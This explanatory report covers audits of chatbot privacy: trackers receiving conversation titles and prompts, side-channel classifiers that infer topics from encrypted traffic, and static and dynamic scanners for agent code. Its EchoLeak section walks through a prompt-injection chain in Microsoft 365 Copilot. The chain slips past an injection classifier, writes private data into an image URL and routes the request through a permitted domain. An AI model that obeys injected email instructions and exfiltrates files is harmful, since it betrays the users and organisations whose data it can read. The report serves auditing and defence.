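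Two studies measured tracking in chatbot services in May 2026. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the websites of 42 chatbots and found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined nine well-known services more closely, including their Android apps.

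### Recording what the browser sends

Bekos and colleagues took 25 general-purpose chatbots from a popularity ranking, keeping those with a website and free accounts. They added 17 that specialize in education, health or legal advice, where people are likely to reveal sensitive information.

The researchers ran each website in a browser controlled by Puppeteer, which let them record the address, cookies and contents of every outgoing request. Requests are recorded inside the browser before they are encrypted, so the auditor can read everything, unlike someone watching the network. In each session on a general-purpose chatbot, a researcher created an account, asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and switched between the two conversations. The team then searched the requests to trackers for the exact prompts and the titles the chatbot had given the conversations.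 This search would miss text that a tracker had shortened, compressed or encrypted.

Recorded requests don't show what triggered them or where on the page a script found the text, so the researchers used VisibleV8, a modified version of the Chromium browser that logs every call a script makes to the browser's functions. They recorded separate sessions for submitting a prompt, opening an earlier conversation, deleting one, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button. If a title reached Google only in the session where they opened an earlier conversation, that action was the trigger. The log also showed what the script had read before it sent the request.

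Reading a site's Content Security Policy, which lists the outside domains the page may use, is a quicker check but a poor guide to leaks. You.com's policy listed 66 third-party domains and Claude's listed 56. You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing each prompt a user submitted, but the researchers found no titles or prompts going from Claude to trackers.

### How a title reaches an analytics script

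Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether they can take sertraline, an antidepressant, while pregnant. The chatbot answers and names the conversation "Sertraline during pregnancy". It shows this name in the sidebar and also makes it the title of the web page, which appears on the browser tab. The leak then takes four steps:

1. The user returns to the conversation by clicking its name in the sidebar. The site replaces the text on the screen without loading a new page.
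2. The Google Analytics script treats this as a page view.
3. The script reads the page title from a property called `document.title`.
4. It sends Google a request containing `dt=Sertraline%20during%20pregnancy`, usually with a cookie that identifies the browser.

On a shop's website, the same script would report "Men's Running Shoes". Nobody has to set out to collect conversations for this to happen.

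A chatbot usually writes a conversation's title after its first answer, so the first page view a tracker records may not include it. Of the nine platforms that Bekos and colleagues examined with VisibleV8, six leaked a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question, and all nine did so when the user opened an earlier conversation. An auditor who only submitted one prompt would have missed the leaks in the other three, QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn.

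You.com leaked prompts by putting them in the page's URL, so any script that recorded the URL also collected the prompt.

Meta's script reads the title element directly rather than through `document.title`, so an auditor who watched only that property would miss it. Microsoft Clarity records pages so that developers can replay a visit, and on ZenoChat and Writesonic it captured the prompt from the input box before the conversation had a title. On Manus, an Amplitude tracker recorded the text of whatever the user clicked, including conversation names in the sidebar. Giving every page the same title would stop the Google and Meta scripts from reading conversation names from the title, but it would not stop Clarity or Amplitude.

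### Conversations linked to email addresses

The specialized chatbots made fewer requests per prompt than the general ones but sent a larger share of them to trackers.

| Finding | 25 general-purpose chatbots | 17 for education, health and law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per prompt | 540 | 353 |
| Share of requests going to trackers | 22% | 39.7% |
| Platforms sending titles | 13 | 8 |
| Platforms sending whole prompts | 4 | 5 |
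| Platforms sending one company both the email address and conversation text | 8 | 7 |

The totals slightly overstate the number of services because they count iAsk twice, once for its main service and once for its companion mode. At Character.AI and PolyBuzz, the title contains only the name of the character the user is talking to. The paper also mentions legal chatbots that sent prompts about immigration status, but its results table shows only titles leaking from the two services.

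A tracker that receives a conversation title with a cookie can add the title to a profile of that browser without knowing who the user is, but an email address can identify them. Writesonic and You.com sent the email address and conversation text in the same request. AI Lawyer sent the address and conversation titles together to Meta and ByteDance. Four other general-purpose chatbots sent the address and conversation data separately, but with a common identifier. Kimi and PolyBuzz sent both to Google without a common identifier, so Google would have had to match them by other means, such as the user's IP address.

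Some sites hash a user's email address before sending it to a tracker. This gives little protection because an advertising company can hash the addresses it already knows and look for a match (Cornelißen, 2026, *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*).

### Nine services on the web and on Android

Oliveira and colleagues, most of whom work at IMDEA Networks in Madrid, chose nine chatbots for their popularity: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. According to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026), they tested from Spain with prompts about health. They varied the cookie choice, the type of account, and whether the user shared the conversation. They analyzed each combination once, because pilot runs had given consistent results.

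For the eight services with Android apps, the team analyzed each app's code with Androguard and also ran the app on a Pixel 3a phone they had modified to observe it. Reading only the code would miss scripts that load while the app runs. WebViews, which are browser windows inside an app, accounted for about 71 percent of the distinct internet endpoints the apps contacted, and 98 percent for Grok.

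Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps also passed on something from the conversation, such as its link, title or text. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that Perplexity's Android app sent what users typed to Wingify, a testing service.

Rejecting cookies stopped only some of the tracking. Rijo reports that 80.8 percent of third-party services stayed active after the user refused cookies, though this figure doesn't measure how much data each still received. Cornelißen reports that trackers continued to collect data at four of the nine services. Oliveira and colleagues found no clear difference between free and paid accounts, but did not test business plans.

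### Links that open a conversation

Conversation links were the most common leak. Five websites sent them to trackers, and three did so even without the user's consent to cookies. How much a link reveals depends on who can open it. Grok let anyone with the link read a conversation unless the user changed the setting, and Perplexity did the same for people without an account.

The team published early results for four services in May. *LeakyLM*, a critique of that report by ndurner, argues that it was more dramatic than its evidence justified, because a leaked link could give access to the conversation only at Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. The distinction is fair, since a private ChatGPT link identifies the conversation the user has open but doesn't let a tracker read it. The team also has no evidence that any tracker used the public links to read conversations.

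Test links planted in Grok conversations, much like those Dragos put in its prompts, received 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries over hours and days. The visits could have come from 70 visitors or from one automated system with many addresses, and the count doesn't show how the links were obtained.

When users shared a conversation, all nine services let anyone with the link read it without logging in. Trackers from nine outside companies ran on the shared pages. Grok's pages sent Meta and TikTok a screenshot of the conversation and text from the prompt.

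### Why the two audits disagree

Bekos and colleagues also tested all nine of these services in the same month. Among these nine, they found titles leaking from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok. For the Madrid study, Zahn also lists Grok, but with Gemini and Le Chat instead of ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

The two studies' results differ partly because of their definitions. Oliveira and colleagues counted Google's advertising and analytics services as third parties even for Google's own Gemini, while Bekos and colleagues excluded domains belonging to the chatbot's owner. Claude leaked conversation links in the Madrid study but nothing in the other, where the search covered only titles and prompts. Location and cookie consent may also matter, since Bekos and colleagues tested from the eastern United States and always accepted cookies.

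Neither study repeated its sessions enough to rule out chance differences, a concern the reviewers of *Penny for Your Prompts* raised. Websites also change quickly. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question before Bekos and colleagues could examine them with VisibleV8. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 20 chatbots, found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Microsoft the full text of conversations. Bekos and colleagues found that Genspark and ChatOn leaked only titles, and that SeaArt leaked neither titles nor prompts. A list of leaking chatbots is therefore hard to interpret without the date, country, cookie choice and definition of a leak.

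### European privacy law and the responses

The ePrivacy Directive is one of two European laws that apply. Its Article 5(3) requires consent before a website uses tracking pixels or persistent identifiers. According to Cornelißen, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers that the requirement also covers a script that sends the data through a server. Trackers that run after a user has refused cookies are therefore the clearest concern.

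The second law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies to have a legal basis for handling personal data and to inform users clearly. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* identifies problems with both requirements. Privacy policies mention sharing data with "business partners" but don't clearly state that this includes conversations. Bekos and colleagues found several policies that denied selling or sharing data for targeted advertising, although advertising or analytics trackers on those sites collected conversation text. Oliveira and colleagues point out possible conflicts with the law but leave regulators to decide whether a company broke it.

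The researchers reported their findings to European and British regulators on April 13. Spain's regulator cited the work in May and asked for the European Data Protection Board to discuss it in June. In late September, *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (del Castillo, 2026) reported that European authorities were analysing the findings.

xAI, which owns Grok, had not replied to the researchers by September, and Grok's conversation links were still public by default on September 10. Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on April 3, possibly because of a class action in the United States. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy in August, but the researchers don't know whether their work prompted it.

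Bekos and colleagues notified every platform that was still leaking. TheLawGPT fixed the problem by changing its tracker's settings. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace forwarded the report to the responsible teams, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged it.

### Tracking that moves to the server

A browser recording shows only the first server that receives the data. If a user accepts all cookies on Claude, the page sends events to an Anthropic domain, and Anthropic's servers forward them to eleven advertising platforms. Grok sends conversation links and titles to Meta and TikTok in a similar way. Ad blockers can't stop the forwarding because the browser never contacts the advertising companies.

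The researchers learned of Claude's eleven destinations from configuration data that the browser downloads. Outsiders couldn't see this information if a company kept it on its own servers. Bekos and colleagues count a leak only when the browser contacts another company's domain, so a chatbot that moved its trackers to a server could drop off their list even if the same advertisers still received the same titles.

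To check for this, an auditor needs the server's code, its tracking configuration or records of its outgoing traffic. Canaries would not help much, because an advertising company has no need to use them.

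## The Whisper Leak study of encrypted traffic

Trackers read a conversation before the browser encrypts it. Once it is encrypted, someone watching the network may still be able to work out its subject from the size and timing of the packets. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognize one sensitive topic in the encrypted traffic of 28 models. The observer sends nothing, so neither the user nor the provider can notice the attack.

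### Token lengths in packet sizes

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of a message but adds only a constant amount to its length. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that streaming tokens over TLS therefore exposes the length of every token.

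Their example sentence is "I have an itchy rash". If each word is a token that includes the space before it, the tokens have 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5 characters. If the service wraps each token in 100 bytes of fixed text, the observer sees packets of 101, 105, 103, 106 and 105 bytes and subtracts 100 from each to get the token lengths. Some services resend the whole answer so far with every new token, in which case the differences in size between successive packets give the same lengths.

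Many sentences fit any given sequence of lengths. Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter ones, so there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ____ and a ____" with one of each. They trained a language model to pick the most likely text, using the previous sentence as context and sample answers to learn the assistant's style. Counting a reconstruction as correct if it was close in meaning, even if the wording differed, the model reconstructed 29 percent of answers and inferred the topic of 55 percent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives 27 and 53 percent for the same work.

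### Speculative decoding

A second leak comes from speculative decoding, which many providers use to speed up answers. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once instead of generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, so predictable text arrives in quick bursts and difficult text arrives more slowly.

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr used packet timing and sizes to identify which of two topics, medicine or programming, a question was about. They were right 79 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 82 percent with GPT-4o.

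In a simpler test, the attacker had to tell which of two known prompts a user had sent to Claude 3 Opus. The attack was at first right only 60 percent of the time, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which blurred the timing. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so Carlini and Nasr could work out how many tokens a packet held from its size. After they corrected for this, the attack was right every time.

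Packet sizes can also reveal the drafting pattern without any timing data, because correctly drafted tokens leave the server together in a larger packet. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues tested this in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024), using a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Their classifier tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions the user had asked. It was right 77.6 percent of the time using packet sizes and 14.4 percent using timing, compared with 2 percent for random guessing. Accuracy using sizes fell to 24 percent when the model was set to give more random answers. Padding every token to the same length would not stop this attack, because the number of tokens per packet would still vary.

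### One topic and 28 models

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out a topic from general traffic, even if the user's exact question was new. They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it a no-no to launder money?" They sent each version 100 times to every model, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces to make each prompt unique, so that cache hits would not distort the timing.

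The researchers recorded the size of each encrypted chunk and the time gap before the next, then trained three kinds of classifier on these sequences: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order; and DistilBERT, a small language model they adapted to process sizes and gaps as if they were words. They trained on 80 versions of the question and tested on the other 20.

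Whisper Leak scored its classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is essentially the average precision used in the Stanford audit. Guessing would score about 0.5. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 0.97. The paper's text puts these 17 above 0.98, but its results table shows only 12 clearly above that. For most models, sizes helped the classifiers far more than timing did. On Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 1.00 with sizes alone and 0.64 with timing alone.

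### When the topic is rare

These scores have the same limitation as the Stanford audit's, because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. Suppose an internet provider records 1,000,100 conversations, of which 100 are about money laundering. A classifier that catches half of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 50 conversations about money laundering and 10,000 about other topics, so its precision would be about 0.5 percent.

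An observer who plans to investigate people needs to know how many of the flagged users asked about the topic, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that. This classifier labels about 99 percent of conversations correctly, but one that never flagged anyone would label about 99.99 percent correctly.

McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected precision for a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. In general, if the classifier catches a share *r* of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others,

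$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}.$$

| Model and provider | Score in the ordinary test | Tokens per packet | Projected precision when catching 20% | Projected precision when catching 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.000 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 0.991 | 4.4 | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 0.986 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 0.912 | 6.0 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
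| GPT-4o, Microsoft Azure | 0.901 | 1.0 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 0.835 | 55.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

An observer who caught 20 conversations about money laundering with GPT-4o on Azure would also flag about 5,000 others, although the model looks vulnerable in the ordinary test. For 17 models, by contrast, the projected precision was 100 percent when the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations.

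These 100 percent precision figures are much less certain than they look. For several models, precision drops to exactly 10.5 percent when the classifier must catch half the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce that number. The 100 percent figures therefore seem to reflect zero false alarms in a sample of this size. At 95 percent confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13 percent, and precision when catching a fifth of the target conversations could be as low as 1.5 percent. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, acknowledges that the volume and diversity of the data limit these projections.

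The background questions may also have helped the classifiers, because few Quora questions resemble a question about whether a financial crime is legal. A classifier that had only learned to recognize short legal answers could do well in this test but wrongly flag many people at a law firm who ask about other legal topics.

However, a real observer could do better than the researchers. In their experiment with 121,111 recordings from GPT-4o on Azure, scores rose with the amount of training data. An observer could also watch one person over many conversations and wait for several matches.

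### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds meaningless text of varying length to each message, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes in fake messages. They measured padding on a live service and simulated the other two on recorded traffic. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

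| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding (Azure) | 0.975 | 0.929 | A little more data |
| Batches of five tokens (OpenAI) | 0.982 | 0.948 | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
| Packet injection (OpenAI) | 0.981 | 0.933 | Two to three times as much traffic |

The other defences worked better on some other models. In the simulation, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models. Injection reduced the size-based score from 0.90 to 0.72 for Grok 3 mini, but did nothing for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Batching can also fail in practice, as it did for the Qwen models, where Alibaba was already sending more than four tokens at a time.

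Random padding hides the length of each token but not the number of packets or the gaps between them. Wei and colleagues had to pad every packet to 1,024 bytes before their own attack did no better than guessing, and this made the text data 230 times larger. A provider could instead send the whole answer at once. That removes the sequence of packets, but users would be unable to start reading until the whole answer was generated.

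Cloudflare adopted random padding after the work by Weiss and colleagues. After McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text in a field called `obfuscation`, and Mistral does much the same in a field called `p`. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on Azure. The main test partly supports this, because for every model that scored below 0.97, the projected precision was at most 4 percent when the classifier had to catch a tenth of the target conversations. But Microsoft was judging its own fix, and the attack improves with more data.

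### Padding that stops at the developer's server

A provider's padding protects only its own connection. For example, when an insurer's claims assistant receives a padded answer, its server removes the padding and streams the text to the employee's browser. Unless the insurer adds its own padding, someone monitoring the office Wi-Fi can see the original token lengths.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, examined seven common ways of building an LLM application and found full defences in only one. They write that most developers who build on somebody else's model can't easily add padding, because it means changing how the application streams text. Their attack recovered an average of about 70 percent of the information in each conversation on medical and legal applications. The attacker had first used the same application to collect similar conversations and their traffic, which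 a curious colleague could also do.

Developers can also turn off the provider's protection. OpenAI's `include_obfuscation` setting is on by default, but OpenAI suggests in its developer documentation (*Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*) that developers who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth.

### Measurements from 2026

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found that the leak extends beyond one carefully chosen topic. They sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to ten open models on their own server. A classifier that saw only the answer's traffic sorted unseen prompts into six categories, such as code, mathematics and summaries, with 67.4 percent accuracy, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. The abstract's higher figure of 76.7 percent doesn't match this test.

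The results also suggest that a defence has to hide both packet sizes and timing. Accuracy fell only to 59.0 percent without packet sizes and to 60.1 percent without timing. The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. An observer who saw the traffic of just one agent could identify the task 66.5 or 78 percent of the time, depending on how the team was organized.

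The study is weaker evidence about surveillance than it may seem. The researchers only tested the classifier on a short list of options, not on finding a rare topic among thousands of others. They also recorded traffic on their own machines, without the noise of a long internet route, and did not test the fixes at OpenAI, Mistral, xAI or Microsoft.

### Re-testing a provider after a fix

An auditor can begin by decrypting an answer on their own computer and checking that the padding is there and that its length varies. They should check the website, the phone app, the API and any application that passes the answers on separately. Zhang and colleagues reported in October 2025 that OpenAI padded its web chatbot but not its API, whereas McDonald and Bar Or date OpenAI's fix to August. Zhang and colleagues may have taken their measurements before the fix.

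The auditor then has to train a new classifier on traffic recorded after the fix. Rerunning the old one would prove little, because a real attacker would retrain and the old classifier may fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. Carlini and Nasr's classifier for GPT-3.5 fell to the level of guessing within about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. The auditor can start from the code that McDonald and Bar Or published for recording traffic and training classifiers.

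An auditor can send the same prompts with OpenAI's obfuscation padding on and off, in random order, and train a separate classifier on each set of traffic. If the classifier for unpadded traffic scores high and the one for padded traffic scores low, the padding is the likely reason. If both score low, the test may be too weak to detect the leak. The classifiers should use both packet sizes and timing, and the background questions should include some on subjects close to the target topic, such as tax evasion.

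Showing that a fix works can take far fewer questions than showing that an attack still works. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic, and the new classifier catches a fifth of those conversations. If it raises five false alarms among 2,340 background questions, its precision is almost certainly below 3 percent. If it raises no false alarms, the auditor can't tell whether its precision is 2 percent or 100. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least half of the flagged conversations are on the target topic, the auditor would need about 150,000 background questions with no false alarms.

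A good result applies only to the system as the provider ran it when the auditor recorded the traffic. If the provider later turns on speculative decoding or changes how many tokens it puts in a packet, the traffic changes and the auditor has to record it again.

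## EchoLeak and audits of application code

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that they could extract the text of private files from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs, by sending an employee one email. The flaw, called EchoLeak and registered as CVE-2025-32711, combined a prompt injection with weaknesses in several other parts of the product, none of which would have leaked the data alone.

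### From an outside email to a web request

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats and copies relevant passages into the prompt. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email its staff, and Copilot then searches those emails too. The researchers wrote a long email covering many workplace subjects, so that some part of it would match whatever the employee asked about.

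The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for blocking prompt injections by wording the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient, with no mention of AI. Once retrieval had put the email next to internal documents, the model followed the instructions and wrote private information into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.

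A browser loads an image as soon as it appears on the page, which would send the image's address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server. Copilot's page had a Content Security Policy that allowed images only from listed domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses on a user's behalf. The researchers used that service to pass the request on to the attacker's server.

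| Step | Boundary that failed | Check for an auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The email reaches the mailbox | The classifier for prompt injections | Send harmless test instructions in many wordings, including some addressed to a person, and count how many get through |
| Retrieval copies it into the prompt | Separation of outside messages from internal files | Email a unique phrase from an outside account, ask ordinary questions, and search the logs for prompts that contain both the phrase and private files |
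| The model follows it | Separation of instructions from data | Plant a harmless instruction, such as adding a certain word, and count how often the model obeys |
| The answer includes an outside image | The link filter | Run every form of link and image that the page can display through the filter |
| The browser requests the image | The list of permitted domains | Look on each domain for a service that will fetch any address |
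| The answer doesn't cite the email | The list of sources | Compare the sources in the answer with the retrieval log |

Several of these parts worked as their designers intended. Retrieval found a relevant email, the browser loaded an image, and the Teams service fetched an address, so separate tests of each could have passed. An auditor can check the link filter and the permitted domains without tricking the model, by feeding the interface prepared answers as if the model had written them. The result then doesn't depend on how an attacker words the email.

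Fixing the link filter would have stopped this attack. Removing the Teams service from the permitted domains would have stopped only the automatic version, because an employee could still have clicked a link. The researchers also found a second route through SharePoint, which worked if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. After a fix, an auditor should therefore repeat the original attack and look for other routes.

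### Microsoft's fix and whether customers were harmed

Microsoft needed about five months to fix EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. It then corrected the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies made the flaw public on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

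There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft said that Aim had reported it "before our customers were impacted", and Aim knew of no victims either. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organizations at risk. A victim would have been unlikely to notice, because Copilot's answer didn't cite the email and the browser contacted only a Microsoft domain. Microsoft was best placed to check, because the outgoing requests passed through its service, but its statement doesn't describe how it checked.

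Aim calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question that brings the email into the prompt. Reddy and Gujral (2025) overstate how new the attack was when they write in *EchoLeak* that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. Willison (2025) writes in a blog post about Ravia's account that he had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email, but the victim had to click a link.

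*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research. Hidden instructions in an email could make the research agent search the user's inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither a recording of the user's browser nor the employer's network monitoring would have shown it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

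### Why a better filter is not enough

Prompt injection gets its name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that LLMs have no equivalent defense. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

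David C therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker can trick into using privileges the attacker lacks. In EchoLeak, the sender could not read the company's files, but Copilot could. Natanzi and Tang similarly note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. To judge how serious an injection is, an auditor has to know what the application lets the model read and do.

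### Reading the code and configuration

An auditor with access to the source code can look for dangerous data paths before anyone exploits them. The usual method is static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. The tool marks the places where untrusted data enters (sources) and the operations that could do damage with the wrong input (sinks), then searches for paths from sources to sinks.

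Suppose the insurer's claims assistant has a tool that looks up a claim. The model supplies the claim number, and the code pastes it into a database command. An instruction hidden in a customer's letter could make the model supply database code instead, and the tool might then return every claim. An auditor who treats the model's output as untrusted can trace it from variable to variable until it reaches the database command.

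Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, describe a scanner that automates this for agents, which are applications where a model can call tools. Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score, starting at 0.90 inside a tool and 0.55 elsewhere. If it detects a safety check on the path, it multiplies the score by 0.2, and it hides findings below 0.30. This could hide a real flaw, because one of the checks it accepts is `isinstance()`, a Python function that can confirm that a value is text but not that the text is safe. A finding inside a tool would then fall from 0.90 to 0.18 and be hidden, unless another rule raised the score.

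Agent Audit looks for exposed credentials by searching for more than 40 patterns, such as the opening characters of common API keys. It then measures how random each match looks, because a real key looks more random than a placeholder like "your-key-here". Such a scan before publication might have caught the credential that Together AI's coding agent put on GitHub.

To check permissions, Agent Audit reads the configuration files of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. It flags tools that can reach too much of the disk, come from unverified sources or run without authentication. But a scanner can't determine what a job requires, so the auditor also has to list each tool's permissions and compare them with its task. If the claims assistant only needs to read claim files, permission to change them or open the payroll folder is excessive.

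### What 42 known vulnerabilities can show

Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on 22 code and configuration samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40, missed two and raised six false alarms, which gives its recall and precision:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{40}{40+2} = 95.2\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{40}{40+6} = 87.0\%$$

Of the 42 vulnerabilities, the general-purpose scanner Semgrep found 10 and another, Bandit, found 11, both with no false alarms. The paper gives Bandit's recall as 29.7 percent, which is 11 out of 37. Out of all 42, it would be 26.2 percent.

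The same team built Agent Audit and chose the test cases, so the 42 vulnerabilities in them probably resemble the problems its rules target. Even if they were a random sample of the vulnerabilities in real agents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the scanner's recall would run from about 84 to 99 percent. Precision is likely to be lower on an ordinary project, where there is far more safe code for each flaw. The benchmark is better evidence of what general scanners miss. Semgrep found none of the ten MCP configuration problems and only one of the 12 exposed credentials.

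Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function. If one function receives the model's answer and passes it to another that runs it as a command, the scanner can't trace the answer between them. It analyzes Python in depth, but checks JavaScript and TypeScript only for suspicious text patterns.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, compared Agent Audit with their own tool, also called AgentLens, on two large open-source projects. Manual checks confirmed none of Agent Audit's findings in Langflow, a tool for building agents, and three in Aider, a coding assistant. Some of its false alarms were dummy keys in test files, although it has a rule to give such files less weight. AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow and eight in Aider. Lv and colleagues had a stake in the outcome, but the result still suggests that the 95 percent recall on the benchmark won't carry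 over to real projects.

### Running the agent to confirm a flaw

AgentLens starts from the code but then runs the agent. It maps the agent's components and their connections, marking weaknesses and safeguards. It looks for paths from places an outsider can reach, such as an uploaded file, to dangerous operations, such as running a command. For each path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns, and AgentLens checks whether the agent does something it shouldn't. This approach suits flaws like EchoLeak, where the danger comes from the path through several components.

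AgentLens found 70 candidate paths in five coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVE numbers. One was in Roo-Code, which followed instructions hidden in the comments of a project's README file, much as Copilot followed the email. AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent.

In a separate test on the agent OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15 of 20 publicly known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found at most two on its own. AgentLens still missed a quarter of the known flaws despite using a map and live tests, so a clean report doesn't show that an agent is safe.

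### Caching mistakes that cause no errors

A scanner can also check how an application uses prompt caching. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 caching mistakes that developers had already fixed in ten popular agent projects. In 108 of them nothing crashed and the answers stayed correct, so ordinary tests would have passed. PrivateGPT, for example, put the exact time at the start of the system prompt, so no two prompts began with the same tokens and the cache never produced a hit.

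The researchers built a scanner called CacheLint to find such mistakes. It locates the code that uses caching, compares the code's assumptions with a dated table of what each provider supports, and uses a language model to check whether the code keeps the start of the prompt stable and counts cached tokens correctly. In 571 other projects, 32 of its 37 warnings were real (a precision of 0.86). Developers had confirmed 21 of the 32 and fixed 18, including one in an official Anthropic software library.

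Nobody knows how many mistakes CacheLint missed in those projects. When tested on the 120 known mistakes, it found 94, a recall of 0.78, but the researchers had derived its rules from the same cases. Of the 26 it missed, 24 can be found only by comparing several requests, which CacheLint can't do.

These mistakes waste money and do not leak data, but they can mislead a privacy audit. Twenty-three of the 120 involved wrong counts of cached tokens. For two providers, for example, the coding assistant Cline always recorded zero tokens written to the cache, even though caching worked. An auditor should therefore take the count from the provider's response rather than the application's display.

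Fixing a caching mistake can also make a leak possible. A timestamp at the start of every prompt accidentally acts as a salt by stopping customers from hitting each other's cache entries. If a developer moves it to the end and all customers share one provider account, their prompts start with the same text again, and customers can probe one another's messages. CacheLint's rules check whether caching works, not who shares the cache. The auditor would need another rule, such as flagging any request without a cache key derived from the customer's login.

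### Whether a model can be the security boundary

A security boundary has to hold against an attacker who keeps trying. If a hardened model or a classifier stops 99 percent of injections, and an attacker sends 100 differently worded emails, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. A real attacker can do better by learning from failed attempts.

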